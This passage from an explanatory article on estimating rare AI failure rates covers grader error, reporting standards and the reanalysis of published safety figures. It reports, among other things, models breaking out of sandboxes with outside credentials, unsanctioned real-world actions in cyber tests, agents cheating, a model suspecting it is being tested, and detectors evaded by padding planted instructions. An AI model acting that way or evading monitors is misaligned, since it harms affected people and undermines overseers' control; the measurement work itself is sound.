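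Outside researchers often can't see or change a model's internal workings, so the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) works by varying the prompts. It keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, the final group represents 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. The team used the method to estimate the probability of extremely long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the team cautions that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

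Comparing the methods also requires considering how bad each kind of error is. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that some methods return an estimate of exactly zero when they fail to find a rare event. In their tests on very small models, a method with less bias did well when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were much worse.

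The most impressive savings come from failures that a program can check:

| Method | Reported result | How the test identified failures |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Language-model grader |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three | Code parser or executable tests |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 800 times as efficient | Presence of chosen words or fragments |
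| Liu and colleagues | About half as many samples at best | Trained classifier |
| Eshra and colleagues | As few as 200 evaluations | Reply length or repetition |

### When false flags outnumber the failures

Better sampling doesn't remove a grader's errors. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, and a grader has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision is

0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.001) = 0.8%

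The grader would flag about 101 of every 100,000 replies, although only one is a failure. A perfect sampling method would accurately measure the share of flagged replies, but that share would be about 100 times the true failure rate.

Importance sampling can hide this problem. Suppose an altered model fails half the time, and a developer samples 1,000 of its replies. The grader will flag about 400 of the 500 failures, so nearly all its flags will be correct. But each failure has a weight of only 0.00002, because the original model hardly ever fails. Each harmless reply has a weight of about 2. The 400 correct flags give an estimated rate of 0.8 in 100,000, which is close to the truth, but a single false flag would add 200 in 100,000.

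With 500 harmless replies, there is about a 61% chance of no false flags. Most runs would therefore give a good estimate, but the rest would give estimates at least 200 times too high. The average over many runs would be the same inflated rate that direct sampling gives.

False flags may also affect the finding that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to the same request. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that grader errors can affect their estimates. They used StrongREJECT's own grader, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that people judged only 22% of the replies flagged by that grader to be harmful. That audit used different replies, so the 22% may not apply here, but it is a reason to check a sample of the flagged replies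 before accepting the 74%.

Making the grader accurate enough is difficult. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0008% for half of its flags to be correct at this failure rate. A developer would need to run the grader on about 375,000 labelled harmless replies, with no false flags, to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate was that low.

Checking the flags that matter most takes much less work. In the importance-sampling example, only flagged replies with large weights can inflate the estimate, and there would usually be at most one or two. Two reviewers could read each one independently, since a mistaken human label would add as much to the estimate as a false flag. Reviewers would also have to read some of the unflagged replies to estimate how many failures the grader missed. Because half of the altered model's replies are failures, about one in six of its unflagged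 replies would be a failure, compared with about one in 500,000 of the original model's.

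## What a report of a rare-failure rate should state

A developer can sample carefully, check the grader and correct its count, and then publish a single percentage. Readers can't tell from that percentage what the developer counted or how far the grader's mistakes could have moved it. They need at least the following:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The definition of the failure and the unit counted | Rates per reply, per conversation and per user can differ many times over |
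| Where the outputs came from and how the developer chose them | Hard test prompts and ordinary traffic give very different rates |
| Raw counts of outputs graded, flags and confirmed failures | Nobody can calculate an interval from a percentage alone |
| Recall and false-positive rate for each failure category, with the number of true failures behind them | Overall figures can hide rare-class blindness |
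| Who supplied the reference labels and how often they disagreed | A reviewer's mistake looks like a grader's mistake |
| The corrected rate and its interval | The apparent rate can be many times too high or too low |
| The grader's version, instructions and threshold | Changing any of them can change the rate when the model hasn't changed |

The choice of unit can matter more than any correction. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model output, and a long agent run contains many. If every run had 200 completions and each affected run had one such action, a rate of 0.01% of completions would mean that 2% of runs were affected.

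Anthropic also said that its monitoring had found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. The strength of this evidence depends on how many completions the monitor checked and on its recall for each behaviour, which could easily be lower for deception than for open malice.

Raw counts let readers judge how precise a reported rate is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute. It also reports that the institute had enabled internet access and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%. For 900 of 4,300 runs, the rate would also be 21%, but the interval would be 20% to 22%.

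A developer that searches for incidents should also report how it searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of 481 million transcripts that followed an earlier, incomplete search for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

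Because Anthropic gives these details, readers can treat the scan as a small test of recall. The scan found all four incidents, which puts the lower limit on recall at about 51%. That limit may be too high for other kinds of incident, since all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet.

A report should give a separate number for disagreement between reviewers because the usual intervals don't account for it. Lee and colleagues, for example, treat human labels as the truth and leave disagreement for future work.

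### What medicine and AI guidance ask for

Medical researchers have a similar list, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), first published in 2003. The 2015 version has 30 items. Authors must say how they recruited patients, and whether they took every eligible patient in turn, a random selection or whoever was convenient. They must give the cut-off for a positive result and say whether they chose it beforehand. They must also say whether the people interpreting the test knew the reference standard result, and vice versa. Finally, they must publish a table of test results against the reference standard, with intervals for the accuracy estimates.

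STARD also calls for reporting how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other conditions the remaining patients had. Safety reports would similarly benefit from stating how many failures were veiled and how many harmless outputs resembled failures.

A flow diagram is also useful. In a medical study, it shows how many patients entered, how many had each test and how many dropped out. For a grader, it would show how many outputs each filter removed before anyone read them.

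STARD has no item for a corrected failure rate because it covers the accuracy of a test, not how common a disease is. It is also a reporting standard, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a poor test. STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, adds items about datasets and algorithms, but it covers medical diagnosis.

Guidance on AI evaluation covers parts of the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a voluntary standard that McCaslin and co-authors proposed in 2025 for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers who use an automated grader should identify the grader and say how they checked it. The standard doesn't cover recall on each kind of rare failure, since it deals with what models can do and not how often they misbehave.

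Lee and colleagues point out that existing methods for putting error bars on evaluation results assume the grader is always right. Their method supplies the corrected rate and interval, but it doesn't cover the definition of the failure or how the developer found the outputs.

Evaluations of detectors often omit what a reader needs when failures are rare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that covers every threshold. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed better examples.

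When a detector raises no false flags, a report should state the upper limit on its false-positive rate. One paper did this where many would have printed zero.

### Which published differences would survive grader error

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. It covers one item on the list well by warning that its error rates on hard cases don't represent ordinary traffic. But it gives no sample sizes, intervals or grader error rates for its safety scores.

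Those scores are the share of replies that graders did not flag, to three decimal places. On image prompts about planning attacks, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.995. That drop could come from one flag in 200 replies or 50 in 10,000, and only the second would be good evidence that the model had become worse.

In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

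Gray Swan, a security startup, published cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If a better-than-chance grader makes errors at the same rates on two models, it only narrows the measured gap between their failure rates. A grader whose error rates differ between the models is a greater danger, and graders' error rates did differ in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen. The table shows how large the difference would have to be to produce each gap if the two models really failed equally often. The third column is for a grader whose only mistakes are false flags on the model with the higher measured rate, and the last column is for one whose only mistakes are misses on the model with the lower measured rate.

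| Comparison | Apparent rates | False-positive rate needed | Recall needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 October and August versions, mental health | 7.4% and 72.7% | 71% | 10% |
| Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 | 3.1% and 39% | 37% | 8% |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 24% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 4.1% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 3.3% | 20% |
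| GPT-5 August and October versions, extremism | 6.7% and 7.5% | 0.9% | 89% |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 3.1% and 3.3% | 0.2% | 94% |

Plausible grader error could explain the bottom two differences but not the top two. If a grader caught 80% of Mythos 5.2's failures and 85% of Opus 5.5's, a true rate of 3.9% for both models would produce the published rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. Even with a perfect grader, those rates would differ by only two cases if each model were tested on 1,000 scenarios, and Anthropic would need about 60,000 independent scenarios per model to distinguish them.

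The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is therefore well supported as a comparison with Mythos 5, but not as one with Opus 5.5.

A report should state what kind of grader it used. A program that checks which files an agent opened may make almost no mistakes, while a language model reading the transcript may make many. Anthropic also raised a problem that neither grader would solve. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so even an accurate count of its behaviour in tests may not predict its behaviour in real use.

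In Gray Swan's results, the gap between the models at 0.8% to 8.0% and those above 50% is too large for grader error to explain. The order within each group is less certain. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have the same rate if the grader missed about a fifth of Grok's cheating and none of Gemini's. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is more certain, because the grader flagged only 0.8% of Astra's runs and so can't have raised many false flags on them. For false flags to explain the whole difference, the grader would have to raise them at least five times as often on Fable's runs as on Astra's.

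The small number of scenarios also adds uncertainty. If each scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one and never in the other 24 has a cheating rate of 4.0%. One scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, no matter how many times Gray Swan ran it.

### A model paragraph for Grader A

Suppose that Grader A's 100,000 conversations are a week of traffic on a tutoring product. Reviewers read all its flags and a random 10,000 of the unflagged conversations. The developer could then report the result like this, with the details outside the running example invented:

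> Users had 100,000 conversations with the tutor in the week of 2 November 2026, and Grader A scored all of them. A conversation counts as one failure if any reply gives practical help with hurting a specific person. Grader A (version 3, policy text of 20 October, threshold of 0.5 set beforehand) flagged 1,079 conversations, and reviewers confirmed 80 as failures. Reviewers also read a random 10,000 of the 98,921 unflagged conversations and found 2 failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.10% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.15%). Estimated recall is 80% (53% to 97%), based on 82 confirmed failures, and the false-positive rate is 1.0% (999 of about 99,900). Two reviewers independently labelled each reviewed conversation without knowing whether the grader had flagged it. They disagreed on 41, and a third reviewer decided those. The intervals do not account for failures the reviewers missed.

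The paragraph is about 150 words long, and readers can recalculate every rate in it. They can also see that the interval for recall is wide because it depends on only two missed failures. The number of disagreements is more informative than percentage agreement, which would be 99.6%. Reviewers disagreed on half as many conversations as they confirmed as failures, so a slightly different definition of failure could change the rate considerably.

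A typical report would say only that automated grading found harmful replies in 1.1% of conversations. That is about 11 times the true rate. If failures doubled the following week, the figure would rise only to 1.2%, and most readers would see no change. If the developer then replaced Grader A with Grader B, the published rate would drop to about 0.03% in a week with the original number of failures, and readers would see a 97% improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

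### The cost of labels

The audit in the model paragraph requires reading 11,079 conversations twice. At a minute per reading, that takes about 370 hours, which is more than many small developers can spare. But they can define the failure, describe the sample, count the flags and identify the grader without any labels. A developer who can do only a small audit can still publish it, because readers learn more from a wide interval than from none.

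Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, with about ten outputs of each class, and using the results to divide the remaining labels between the classes so that the corrected rate has the narrowest interval. For Grader A, that would put about 249 of every 250 labels on harmless conversations, since the false-positive rate causes nearly all the uncertainty. Very few labelled failures would be left for estimating recall, so a developer who wants to know what the grader misses has to set aside some labels for that purpose or plant known failures.

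### Privacy and evasion

To find missed failures, reviewers have to read conversations that nothing has flagged, and users have good reason to object to that. A developer can remove names, limit who reads the conversations, or use only those from people who have agreed to it. People who agree may use the product differently from everyone else, so the report should say if the sample includes only them. Publishing the counts seldom reveals anything about a person, although reporting a single failure in a small, named group might.

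Disclosure could also help people avoid detection. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, which an attacker can control. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted instructions cut recall from 77% to 3% for a simple classifier and from 68% to zero for a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls. They tested only the detectors' scores, so the longer instructions might have been less effective at hijacking an agent.

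An attacker could use a detector's features and exact instructions to evade it, which is a good reason to keep them private. An overall recall figure is much less useful to an attacker, but recall by category is more sensitive because it shows where monitoring is weakest. A model might also learn about its monitor if published descriptions ended up in its training data.

A developer can publish overall results and let an outside reviewer see the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how the company evaluated its offline monitors and on the scope of its redactions, and METR based its review on the internal version. The public can tell whether two rates are comparable from a version number that changes whenever the instructions or threshold change.

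### When an uncorrected trend is enough

Developers who need to know whether a model is getting better or worse can use a fixed grader without correcting the apparent rate, if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the outputs come from the same kind of traffic, and there are enough flags to rule out chance. The apparent rate then moves in the same direction as the true rate, but percentage changes are trustworthy only when there are few false flags.

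A fixed grader's error rates can change when the tasks change. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on some kinds of agent work and tested it, with the same threshold settings, on a kind it hadn't seen. On web tasks, its false-positive rate was 10.6%, compared with 0.1% when training had covered the same tasks and tools. On banking tasks, its recall was 35%, compared with about 80% overall in the ordinary test. If a developer's users moved from one kind of task to another, the flag rate could therefore change greatly even if the model failed just as often. Labelling a small sample after each release would reveal changes in error rates as large as these, but not the much smaller changes in false flags that can obscure a rare failure.

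The trend also breaks when the developer changes the grader. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the safeguards just as robust. The drop could come from fewer false flags, more misses or a change in what users asked for, and only the error rates before and after could distinguish these explanations. To keep the trend when replacing a grader, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same outputs for one release and publish both rates.
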